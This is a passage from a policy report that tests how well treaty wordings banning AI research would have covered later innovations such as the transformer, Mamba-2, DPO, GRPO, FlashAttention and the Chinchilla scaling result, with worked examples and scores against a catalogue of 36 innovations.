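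Alternatives also appear quickly. By July 2026, less than two years after Muon appeared, Khona and colleagues had listed ten variants of it. *NorMuon* (2025) reports that ordinary Muon needs 6% more steps to match one of these variants on a model of 124 million parameters, and 15% more on one of 350 million. *Spectral Allocation* (2026) proposes another variant, SAMuon, that needs fewer tokens than a well-tuned Muon. Somebody would have to decide whether each variant's output was still close enough to UVᵀ. The tolerance can't be very tight, since even ordinary Muon gave strengths of 0.69 and 1.11 in the small example.

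Some of the progress came from better ways to divide the work among chips, rather than from the formula. *Dion* (2025) estimates that existing software for Muon would waste a lot of computation on a model the size of Llama 3 405B, because many chips would repeat the same calculation. Khona and colleagues wrote software that assigns whole layers to each chip, so that the chip can calculate the exact update. An entry that describes an update rule does not obviously cover a better way to divide the work, though at large scale the rule may be of little use without one.

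Optimizers are a fairly easy test for narrow entries, which helps their defenders somewhat. If the best successor saves a factor of 1.9 at most, missing it shortens the halt by only months. Missing a successor matters more where it brings a large gain. Narrow entries also had an advantage here because all these optimizers do the same job, turning a gradient into a change of parameters, so a drafter could at least predict where the next one would appear.

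### What a precise list gives away

Readers can also learn from a list of techniques which ones the technical body takes seriously. Wen and colleagues collected published claims for ten new optimizers, nearly all of which were said to make training about twice as fast. A developer who believed the papers would have had no good way to choose among them. Sophia, for example, had a claimed speedup of 2 but showed no significant benefit in their tests, while SOAP had a claimed speedup of only 1.4 and came closest to achieving it. If an official list had named SOAP and Muon but not the others, the developer could have learned where to look without running any experiments.

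The harm would be small for these optimizers, because Wen and colleagues have published their results, code and best settings, and Khona and colleagues have released a library of optimizers that anyone can download. The problem would grow after an agreement took effect, because benchmarks like these would presumably become illegal and the official list might then be the only reliable and current guide to what works. Each new entry would also show that the technical body had recently found something worth banning.

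The technical body could hide the useful entries among useless ones by naming all ten optimizers. This would do little harm, since hardly anyone outside language modelling would miss them. But it would not help much against a developer who can test ten methods. Wen and colleagues used the equivalent of about 12 H100 chips for a comparison far more thorough than such a test.

Unpublished methods are harder to ban by name. Suppose an inspector at an AI company finds a secret optimizer with a gain of 5. The technical body has to describe it well enough for other researchers to recognize it, and for an optimizer that description reveals nearly the whole invention. Muon's central idea, for example, fits into the phrase "replace the gradient with UVᵀ". Keeping the entry secret would avoid revealing the method, but people can't obey a rule they aren't allowed to read. Secrecy would also undercut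 the main argument for narrow entries, which is that people know what is forbidden.

Scher's proposal to register research plans would partly address the risk that narrow entries reveal the methods they prohibit. Officials could keep the sensitive entries secret and reject a project only when its proposed method matches one. Only people who had already thought of the method would learn that it was on the list, but they would also learn that it probably works, which may be the most valuable thing to know about an untested idea. A broad entry reveals much less, because a developer would learn only that optimizers matter from a ban on new optimizers for neural networks.

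## Narrow entries tested on architectures, post-training and inference

Architectures, post-training and inference are a harder test for narrow entries than optimizers are, because some changes in these areas brought much larger gains and others moved the work to a different stage of development. Each example below starts with an entry that a careful drafter might have written shortly before the change, in the terms researchers used then. Hindsight makes it easy to pick an entry that fails, so the comparison also includes broader wordings that the same drafter could reasonably have chosen.

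### From recurrent networks to the transformer

In 2016 the best machine translation systems used LSTMs, so a drafter might have written "LSTMs and other recurrent neural networks for language". A recurrent network carries a running memory from one token to the next, which an LSTM updates by the rule

new memory = f × (old memory) + i × (new content)

The network calculates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, from the current token and its previous output. A small f erases the memory, and a small i keeps the token out of it. Each step needs the result of the step before, so a chip that could do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time.

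The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in June 2017, has no running memory. For each token it calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products to get a match score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. This process is called attention, and during training a chip can do it for every token at once. Its main drawback, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) points out, is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

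The entry on recurrent networks would not have covered the transformer, which Sanderson and colleagues estimate gave a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 in translation. It also would not have covered ConvS2S, which Facebook researchers published a month before the transformer. ConvS2S is a translation system that uses convolutions (explained below) instead of recurrence.

A family-level entry for "attention mechanisms in neural networks" would have covered both. A drafter could have thought of it, because researchers had been adding attention to recurrent translation models since 2014. But in 2016 attention seemed to be an add-on to recurrent networks, so the natural wording was "attention in recurrent networks", which would have failed just as badly. The field-level entry "neural network architectures for language" would have worked without the drafter having to predict how attention would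 be used.

Small experiments would not have helped the technical body foresee this either, because LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale in earlier work that Sanderson and colleagues cite.

### Cheaper forms of attention

By 2019 a drafter would have known that attention mattered and that it used a lot of compute and memory. A sensible family-level entry would have been "methods that reduce the compute or memory used by softmax attention".

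Generating text also takes memory, because the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each key and each value in a head has 64 numbers. It therefore stores 2 × 12 × 12 × 64 = 18,432 numbers per token, or about 19 million for its longest text of 1,024 tokens.

Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values. If the heads of GPT-2 small shared them in groups of four, the model would store 4,608 numbers per token across its layers. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one compressed list of numbers for each token in each layer and recovers the keys and values from it. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer this way, while standard attention with the same 128 heads would store 32,768.

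Sparse attention instead reduces the number of comparisons, because each query is compared with only some of the earlier tokens. In a 2019 version that Sanderson and colleagues describe, the number of comparisons per query grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text of a million tokens needs about a billion comparisons rather than a trillion. They estimate a gain of 4.8 to 7, although the benefit is greatest for very long texts.

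The entry covers all three methods. It includes sparse attention because most sparse methods still apply softmax to the tokens they select, as Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. In this case, an entry for the whole family would have covered several years of inventions, while one that named only sparse attention would have missed the other two methods.

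Linear attention is harder to classify. It leaves out softmax and uses the raw match scores as weights. Suppose the first of two tokens has the key (1, 0) and the value 10, the second has the key (1, 1) and the value 20, and the second token's query is (2, 1). The match scores are 2 and 3, so the output is

2 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 80

But without softmax there is another way to get the same number. The model can add up each value times its key as it reads, and multiply by the query at the end:

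memory = 10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (1, 1) = (30, 20)

output = 2 × 30 + 1 × 20 = 80

The second calculation is a recurrent network with a memory of fixed size. The 2016 entry on recurrent networks, which did not cover the transformer, would therefore arguably have covered linear attention when it appeared in 2020. The 2019 entry might not, because a lawyer could say that the method replaces softmax attention rather than making it more efficient.

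### State-space models

The two calculations also connect attention with a much older idea. Control engineers have used state-space models since about 1960 to describe systems such as aircraft and heating. In such a model,

new state = A × (old state) + B × input

output = C × (new state)

In 2021 researchers began to get good results from neural networks built on state-space equations, and in December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, a language model of this type. An entry written earlier that year for "attention mechanisms for language models" would not have covered it. Adding "state-space models" to the list would have covered Mamba, but it would also have covered the models engineers use to control heating in office buildings, unless the entry was limited to neural networks.

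In 2024 Dao and Gu showed that the two families overlap. If A is a single number at each step, a state-space model gives exactly the same output as linear attention with weights that fade over time. B does the work of the key, C that of the query, and the input that of the value. In the example, let A be ½, so that the first token fades by half before the second arrives:

as a state-space model: ½ × (10, 0) + (20, 20) = (25, 20), and 2 × 25 + 1 × 20 = 70

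as attention: ½ × 2 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 70

The result covers Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu introduced with it, but it doesn't cover standard softmax attention or extend to every state-space model. Reading the code would not settle whether Mamba-2 is attention, because its training program splits the text into chunks and uses the attention calculation within each chunk and the recurrent calculation between chunks.

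Researchers still disagree about whether Mamba-2 is a form of attention. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists it as a form of linear attention. Tan and colleagues treat state-space models as a separate line of work because the models' updates come from dynamical systems rather than from a reformulation of attention, but they add that their categories overlap. A court that had to apply an entry on attention would find experts on both sides, as it would if it had to decide whether Muon is "second-order".

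The gap to softmax attention may be closing too. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) starts from a simplified Mamba-2 and squares the match scores, which needs a larger but still fixed-size memory. It reports that this model is as accurate as softmax attention. A second version applies an exponential to the scores, as softmax does, and reportedly outperforms softmax attention. A developer can therefore go from a state-space model to something close to a standard transformer by changing one function.

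### What counts as a transformer in 2026

Many recent open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) combine these methods. The table shows the layer make-up of some hybrids described in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). It leaves out layers that process each token separately, except for Zamba2, where it counts all layer positions.

| Model | Layers with softmax attention | Other method |
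|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 1 in 4 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion parameters | 4 of 28 | Mamba-2 |
| Nemotron-H, 56 billion | 10 of 64 | Mamba-2 |
| Zamba2, 7 billion | 13 of 81, with shared parameters | Mamba-2 |
| Kimi Linear | A minority | Kimi Delta Attention |

Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention that lets old content fade and, before storing a new value under a key, subtracts what the memory already holds there. Kimi Delta Attention refines it. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, reports that Moonshot AI used Kimi Delta Attention in Kimi K3, an open-weight model of 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026. Kaliaperumal writes that this and another architectural change made scaling 2.5 times more efficient.

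The phrase "for transformers" now has at least three plausible meanings. If it requires softmax attention in every layer that passes information between tokens, or in most of them, it excludes all the models in the table. If one such layer is enough, it covers them all, but a developer could then try to replace the remaining softmax layers, which might make the model worse. Tan and colleagues compared 11 strong open-weight models and concluded that looking up individual tokens remains important in them. Linear attention cannot do this directly because it merges the tokens into one memory.

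A court could also ask which part of a hybrid is essential, but the parts may be hard to separate. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the softmax layers in hybrids look up information, while the linear-attention layers help build the query that determines what the softmax layers look up.

A drafter can avoid the dispute by replacing "transformers" with "neural networks that generate text". The new wording covers pure transformers, hybrids and pure state-space models, and it would have covered LSTMs in 2016. But like the qualifier "for general-purpose models", it leaves out methods that researchers first develop on images.

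### The control on satellite-image software

The US export control of January 2020 on software for satellite images is a real entry that names an architecture. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The software had to be "specially designed" for training a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network" to analyse such images and point clouds, which are sets of points in space. It also had to do all of the following:

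- let the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, in a graphical interface to collect examples with and without the object
- adjust the examples that show the object so that they vary less in scale, colour and rotation
- train a deep convolutional neural network on the examples
- use the trained network to find such objects in other images by matching their rotational patterns

In a convolutional network, each layer slides a small grid of numbers across the image and calculates how well the image matches the grid at every position. These networks dominated image recognition when the rule took effect in January 2020, so the wording was reasonable then. In October 2020, researchers at Google published the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, typically 16 pixels square, and treats each patch as a token. With enough training data, it matched or beat the best convolutional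 networks.

A program with all the other listed features that trained a vision transformer would apparently not have needed a licence. A prosecutor could point out that the step that turns patches into tokens is mathematically a convolution, and that programmers often write it as one, but a single convolution at the start hardly makes the model a deep convolutional network.

The rule was temporary. The Bureau could keep it for one year and extend it twice if the US government sought a matching control from other countries, which it did through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. So the Bureau extended the rule in January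 2021 and again in January 2022. The vision transformer had been introduced before both extensions, but the Bureau changed only the expiry date.

That date was January 6, 2023. A June 2026 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still lists the entry with the same date and no amendment since January 2022, so the special licence requirement has probably lapsed. An entry can stay in the table after it lapses, as the same copy still lists an epoxy with an expiry date in 2016.

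The word "convolutional" did little to protect harmless work, because the satellite imagery and the other features already made the entry very narrow. Replacing "Deep Convolutional Neural Network" with "neural network" would have covered the vision transformer and added few other programs. The task was still to find vehicles in satellite images when the architecture changed. A drafter working on general-purpose AI can't rely on a fixed task as easily, because such systems have no single task to name.

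### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Post-training changed even faster than architecture. Kaliaperumal describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make InstructGPT follow instructions, and then released ChatGPT in November 2022. A drafter in early 2023 would naturally have listed "reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models".

RLHF has three main steps. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The language model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes those with high scores more likely. To stop the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well, the developer maximizes

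average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets how strongly the developer penalizes drift. The distance is the average of log(p ÷ p₀) over the answers the model writes, where p is the new model's probability of an answer and p₀ is the original model's.

### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from the same objective but needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. For a given prompt, the probabilities that maximize the objective are

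p = p₀ × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because there are far too many possible answers. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

reward = β × log(p ÷ p₀) + β × log Z

RLHF's reward model usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(reward of A − reward of B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, so β × log Z disappears from the difference. What remains depends only on the language model's own probabilities, and this is the step that removes the reward model. If A is the preferred answer, the loss for one comparison is

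loss = −log σ( β × log(p(A) ÷ p₀(A)) − β × log(p(B) ÷ p₀(B)) )

RLHF and DPO reach the same probabilities in an example with only two possible answers. Suppose the original model gives A and B a probability of ½ each, β is 1, and the rewards are 1.10 for A and 0 for B. Since exp(1.10) is about 3, RLHF should move the probabilities to ¾ and ¼. The difference in reward can also be calculated from those probabilities, as log(¾ ÷ ½) − log(¼ ÷ ½) = 0.41 + 0.69 = 1.10. With that difference, a person should prefer A three times out of four, and a DPO program given comparisons in that proportion will also settle on ¾ and ¼.

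The program reads a fixed file of comparisons and reduces the loss by gradient descent, as in ordinary supervised training. The model doesn't write new answers during training, so there are none to score.

Whether the 2023 entry covers DPO depends on what "reinforcement learning" means. DPO uses human feedback and shares RLHF's objective, but it is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The inventor of a DPO variant could truthfully tell an inspector that her program contains no reinforcement learning, and the inspector could correctly reply that its loss is derived from a reinforcement learning problem.

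The two methods are also less alike than Mamba-2 and linear attention. They have the same ideal solution only if people's choices follow the assumed formula and the comparisons cover the possible answers well. In practice, RLHF generates and scores new answers during training, while DPO learns from answers already collected, so they usually produce different models. Adding "or any mathematically equivalent method" to the entry might therefore not cover DPO.

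### Automatically checked answers

In February 2024 DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a cheaper form of reinforcement learning for language models. Earlier programs for RLHF usually trained an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, so that they could tell whether an answer was better than usual. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average:

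advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards)

If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The program then changes the parameters to make the right answer more likely.

GRPO can use rewards from any source. If they come from a reward model trained on human choices, the method is a kind of RLHF and the entry covers it. In the GRPO training for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek mostly used questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks with tests. In an experimental version, R1-Zero, this training alone raised the share of problems solved on a mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%.

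| Method | Reinforcement learning? | Human feedback? | Covered by the 2023 entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, as in InstructGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | In its objective, but not in its procedure | Yes | Disputed |
| GRPO with a reward model trained on human choices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO with automatically checked answers | Yes | No | No |

R1-Zero's answer keys are hard to call feedback, even if people wrote them, because they existed before the model wrote anything. This makes it hard to argue that the entry covers R1-Zero. DeepSeek also used human preferences in a late stage of training R1 itself, to make the model more helpful and less harmful. The entry would have prohibited that stage but allowed the one that taught the model to reason.

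The entry "reinforcement learning for language models" would have covered GRPO in both forms but left it unclear whether DPO was covered. A broader family-level entry, "training that makes a language model's better-rated outputs more likely, whatever the source of the ratings", would have covered every row. A careful drafter had a reason to leave out the word "human", because in December 2022 Anthropic described training with feedback from an AI model. The broader wording has the serious drawback that it would also ban research that makes existing models safer, since developers use the same methods to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

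### Progress that does not change the model

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Kaliaperumal credits its better results in mathematics and programming to training on such reasoning and to the extra computation it uses when answering. Earlier that year, a drafter might have written the field-level entry "training methods for general-purpose language models", which would have covered OpenAI's training of o1 but not methods that get better answers from a finished model.

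The simplest such method is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised R1-Zero's competition score to nearly 87% without changing a parameter. The gain was smaller when Kaliaperumal tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 school mathematics problems. The model solved 58 with one attempt each and 62 when it took the most common of four answers, a difference that could easily be chance. A program meant to pick the best answer also reached 62. At least one of the four answers was right for 79 problems, so a perfect way of choosing among them would have solved 17 more.

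Choosing among answers is a research problem that can be studied without training the language model. Kaliaperumal used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how likely each result was to be correct from seven inputs, such as how many of the four answers agreed. Of the 50 results with the highest estimates, 47 were correct. Kaliaperumal designed this analysis after seeing the scores and calls it exploratory.

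The definition in MIRI's November draft leaves out methods that do not change parameters, but the notes on the draft's Article VIII include inference, so it is unclear whether research on better ways to choose among a model's answers is covered. A researcher who invents such a method probably has the stronger case under the text of Article VIII, because its specific item on algorithms concerns training. But the article's opening words, about research that advances toward ASI, are broad enough for a dispute.

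Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation that makes much better use of computation at inference could threaten the agreement with little notice, and they mention OpenAI's o-series as an early sign that progress may depend less on large training runs. They focus on training partly because it is easier to monitor. Inspectors can limit the speed of the connections between chips so that the chips can run existing models but not train new ones, at least with 2025 algorithms. This limit would not stop the use of a better inference method, because the chips would still be running existing models, which the agreement allows.

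Reinforcement learning also blurs the boundary between training and inference. In training like R1-Zero's, the model generates many answers for each parameter update, and generating answers is inference. A developer could generate the answers on chips that inspectors have approved for inference and run the updates on other chips.

A broader entry could cover "methods that improve the output of general-purpose models, whether or not they change the parameters". This would arguably include an office worker's discovery that a chatbot makes fewer mistakes when told to check its work. A narrower entry for "software that makes a model generate and compare several answers" would exclude that discovery and still cover the voting methods, but it would miss a better way to guide one long chain of reasoning.

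### Why the boundaries failed

| Earlier entry | What escaped or became disputed | Reason | Wording that would have covered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks for language | Transformer | Replaced | Neural network architectures for language |
| Software that trains deep convolutional networks on satellite imagery | The same software with a vision transformer | Replaced | The same entry with "neural network" |
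| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training on automatically checked answers | Source of rewards replaced | Training toward better-rated outputs from any source |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | DPO | Re-derived | Training toward better-rated outputs from any source |
| Attention mechanisms | Mamba-2 | Re-derived | Any method of passing information between tokens |
| Training methods for language models | Voting among answers and choosing the best | Moved to inference | A separate entry on inference |

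Where researchers replaced a method, the new one did the same job differently, so wording that described the job would have covered both. The drafter could have written "neural network architectures for language" without predicting the transformer, as long as she didn't assume that a good architecture had to be recurrent.

Re-derivation is less predictable because it can widen or narrow what an entry appears to cover without any change to its wording. A prosecutor could use Dao and Gu's proof to argue that an entry on attention covers Mamba-2, while developers could use the derivation of DPO to argue that an entry on RLHF does not cover their work. Describing what the program calculates, rather than the theory behind it, would settle whether the entry on attention covers Mamba-2. DPO, however, calculates something different from RLHF, so an entry meant to cover it needs wording about its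 goal.

The move to inference is the only case in the table where a field-level entry failed. "Training methods for language models" covers every optimizer, every form of RLHF and DPO, and training methods nobody has invented yet, but it does not cover inference. Existing reasoning models make this gap more serious because developers have already trained them to use long computation well. If a halt began now, researchers could keep looking for better ways to use those models without doing any forbidden training.

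## Scoring lists against the innovations that came later

Judging entries only against famous innovations such as the transformer, RLHF and Muon may make narrow entries look worse than they are. A fairer test is to list all the known innovations behind a finished model and count how many an entry would have covered.

### A catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett's 2025 catalogue, which supplied the figures on scale limits and warp specialization, makes such a count possible. He began with two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and three earlier models that they build on. He went through their technical reports and listed the pre-training innovations that the developers had used or cited as an inspiration. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the computation used in its experiments, and noted the speed of the hardware. The experiments in the transformer paper,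 for example, used a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight P100 chips.

The 36 innovations fall into six categories:

- architecture (8)
- data and tokenization (4)
- efficiencies, meaning cheaper ways to carry out a training step, such as storing numbers in 8 bits (7)
- scaling laws, which predict how the loss depends on model size and data (2)
- distributed training, which spreads a run over many chips (9)
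- the training process, including optimizers (6)

Barnett tested how far limits on computation would have held back this research. The cap of eight H100 chips mentioned earlier would still have allowed about half of the innovations. A cap on total operations, equal to the training computation of the full-size GPT-2, gave much the same result. By a count of his table, 14 of the 23 innovations with a known hardware figure fit within eight H100s, one of them right at the limit. Researchers under a cap could also have used fewer chips for longer, so the real effect would probably have been smaller.

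Caps may have more effect in future. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the computation used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware grew about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s.

### How many innovations each entry covers

The scores below are this report's own classification of Barnett's 36 innovations, since Barnett did not score any list of prohibited research. Other readers might classify a few of them differently. An innovation counts as covered only if the ordinary meaning of the entry clearly includes it. The last two columns are for hypothetical lists written at the end of 2019, when 26 of the innovations were still to come, and at the end of 2022, when 14 were.

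| Entry | Level | All 36 | 26 after 2019 | 14 after 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order optimizers for transformers | Technique | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every catalogued technique already published, by name | Technique | – | 3 | 3 |
| Optimization methods, read as optimizers | Family | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Methods that reduce the compute or memory used by softmax attention | Family | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ways of dividing training among processors | Family | 10 | 7 | 3 |
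| Neural network architectures for language | Field | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| The seven examples in the book's Article II | Mixed | 28 | 19 | 12 |
| Optimization methods, read as anything that improves training | Field | 32 | 23 | 12 |

All 36 items are successes, so the scores measure recall but not precision. A ban on all research would score 36 out of 36, and the catalogue can't show how much harmless work any list entry would have stopped.

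"Second-order optimizers for transformers" covers nothing in the catalogue unless a court accepts the view that Adam approximates a second-order method, because AdamW is the only optimizer listed. Despite its name, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) manages memory and leaves the rule that updates the parameters unchanged. When eight chips train GPT-2 small together in the ordinary way, each chip keeps its own copy of Adam's two running averages, which total 248 million numbers. With ZeRO, each chip stores an eighth of them, 31 million, and the chips exchange results.

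If "optimization methods" means anything that improves training, the same entry covers 32 of the 36 innovations instead of 1. The four exceptions are warp specialization, which its inventors developed for combustion chemistry, and three methods that mainly make a finished model cheaper to run. An official and a researcher could both read the entry in good faith and disagree about 31 innovations.

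The second row of the table assumes a drafter who, at the end of 2019, correctly predicts which ten published techniques Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 will use, and lists those ten by name and no others. This list covers only 3 of the next 26 techniques: two later versions of ZeRO, and PTD-P, a system that includes one of the listed ways of dividing a model. In 2022 the same drafter could list 22 techniques and would cover 3 of the next 14.

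In that score, "the transformer" means the 2017 design. If the entry covered all research on transformers, it would cover nearly every later item, because by 2020 almost everybody working on language models used them. An entry for a technique that the whole field has adopted works like an entry for the field itself, even though its wording looks narrow.

Apart from a catch-all, the list that scores best is the seven examples in Article II of the book's draft treaty, treated here as a closed list. Of its 19 hits on innovations after 2019, 7 come from ways of dividing the work, 6 from architectures, 5 from training algorithms, and 1 from data curation. Optimizers, tokenizer methods and data generation add none. Across the whole catalogue, the list misses eight items: two scaling laws, three methods that use 8-bit numbers, and three ways of making a chip do the same calculation faster.

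A hardware cap and this list would have complemented each other. A cap of eight H100s would have blocked 9 of the 23 innovations with a known hardware figure, and the list covers 10 of the other 14. The four that neither covers all concern how chips carry out a calculation: warp specialization, an 8-bit method called LLM.int8(), and two ways of computing attention.

### Innovations that give the same result

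Thirteen of the 36 innovations are mathematically equivalent to what they replaced, apart from rounding. They save time or memory without changing the trained model.

FlashAttention, from 2022, is the best known. In the usual calculation, the chip works out a softmax weight for every earlier token, stores all the weights, and then averages the values. Suppose three tokens have values of 10, 20 and 30, and the exponentials of their match scores are 1, 2 and 5. The output is

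(1 × 10 + 2 × 20 + 5 × 30) ÷ (1 + 2 + 5) = 200 ÷ 8 = 25

FlashAttention works through the tokens in blocks and keeps only running totals. After the first two tokens, the totals are 50 and 3. The third token adds 150 and 5, which brings them to 200 and 8, and 200 ÷ 8 is again 25. Because the chip never stores the full set of weights, it spends less time moving data to and from its large, slow memory.

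Sanderson and colleagues give FlashAttention a compute-equivalent gain of 1, meaning no gain, because it does not reduce the number of operations needed to train a model. Yet they report that it makes attention two to four times faster than a standard implementation. In their experiments, it cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for a model of about 50 million parameters, and from 484 minutes to 320 for one of about 110 million.

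An entry that names an effect therefore has to name the right one. "Methods that reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability" would miss all thirteen, but "methods that reduce the chip-hours needed" would cover those that save time. The November draft refers to computing resources, which could include chip time.

Testing what a program calculates also fails to identify FlashAttention, which gives the same output as ordinary attention for every input. An inspector could identify Muon by feeding it a matrix and looking at the output, but to tell FlashAttention from ordinary attention, they would have to read the code or time how long it runs.

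Inventors can test many of these methods without training a model, because they already know the methods won't change the result. Eight of the thirteen took a negligible number of operations, so a limit on the size of training runs would not have affected them. But some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. PTD-P's developers used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, which inspectors of large clusters might notice.

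Ten of the thirteen are ways of dividing training among processors, so the single family-level entry covers them without mentioning equivalence. Whether they are worth banning depends on the rest of the agreement. A better way to coordinate a thousand chips is of little use to a developer who is allowed to own only eight. But ZeRO-Offload fits a larger model on a single graphics chip by moving part of the work and data to the computer's ordinary processor and memory, so it would help somebody trying to avoid inspection.

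### Weighting the innovations by effect

A simple count of innovations gives the transformer the same weight as RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a model at a steady size with slightly less computation than earlier methods. The study by Gundlach and colleagues offers a rough way to correct this.

In tests of single changes to a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.17. Rotary position encoding, a way to mark where each token stands, reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and replacing the older layer normalization with RMSNorm reduced it by a factor of 1.09. AdamW did no better than Adam. Reverting four components at once to roughly their 2017 state increased the computation needed by a factor of only 1.33, although multiplying the separate results predicts 3.55. Architectural refinements after the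 transformer therefore contributed little at this scale.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each type:

loss = 1.9 + a × C^(−b)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. For the LSTM, a is 39.7 and b is 0.067. For a transformer with the older components, a is 74.9 and b is 0.089, so its loss falls faster as computation C grows. With these rounded values, an LSTM needs about 37 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and about 1,400 times as much to match one trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023.

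At that budget they account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, and Chinchilla scaling, which balances model size and data better, contributes 3.7. Everything else contributes about 2.6, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add. The transformer accounts for 72% of the logarithmic total and Chinchilla scaling for 16%.

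| Category | Innovations | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 72% from the transformer, at most 12% from the rest |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 16%, from Chinchilla |
| Distributed training | 9 | None, since the number of operations stays the same |
| Efficiencies | 7 | None for the four equivalent ones; the others untested |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | Omitted as too uncertain |
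| Training process | 6 | Negligible for AdamW; the others untested |

With these weights, the seven examples in Article II score much worse than they do by count. The transformer was already public by the end of 2019, so the measured gain after that date consists of Chinchilla's factor of 3.7 and a factor of at most 2.6 from other changes, some of which also predate 2020. The seven examples cover 19 of the 26 later innovations, or 73%, but at most 42% of that gain, because they miss Chinchilla. An entry for "scaling laws" covers only 2 of the 26 innovations but at least 58% of the gain.

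Some of the gain needed no new research. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers was worth a factor of about 77 at 2017 computing budgets. It was worth several times more by 2023 because developers trained larger models. No list written after 2017 could have prevented that increase, though a cap on computation could have. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats this dependence on scale as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will be ineffective without limits on computation.

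The gains were so concentrated that two narrow entries would have been enough, but a drafter would have had to name both innovations in advance. The field-level entry on architectures would have covered the transformer without naming it, but only the catch-all entry in the table would have covered Chinchilla.

### The Chinchilla result

A developer with a fixed budget of C ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase in budget into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind concluded that the two should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla accordingly. They fitted the formula

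loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where the second term is the loss from having too few parameters and the third is the loss from having too little text. The table applies both rules to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, with the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use.

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 2.22 |
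| 2022 | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 2.12 |

The 2020 rule makes the model far too large for its data. With the better division, about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP is enough to reach a loss of 2.22, hence the factor of 3.7.

This result doesn't fit naturally in a list of techniques, because a developer can keep the same architecture, optimizer and code and change only two numbers, the model size and the amount of data. An entry for "research on how to divide computation between model size and data" would cover it, but a drafter at the end of 2019 would have had to think of this before OpenAI's rule appeared. Broad wording about effects does better. The book's draft restricts improvements in "the efficiency of AI development", which seems to include a better rule for dividing computation. The November draft would cover the result only if a factor of 3.7 counts as "dramatic".

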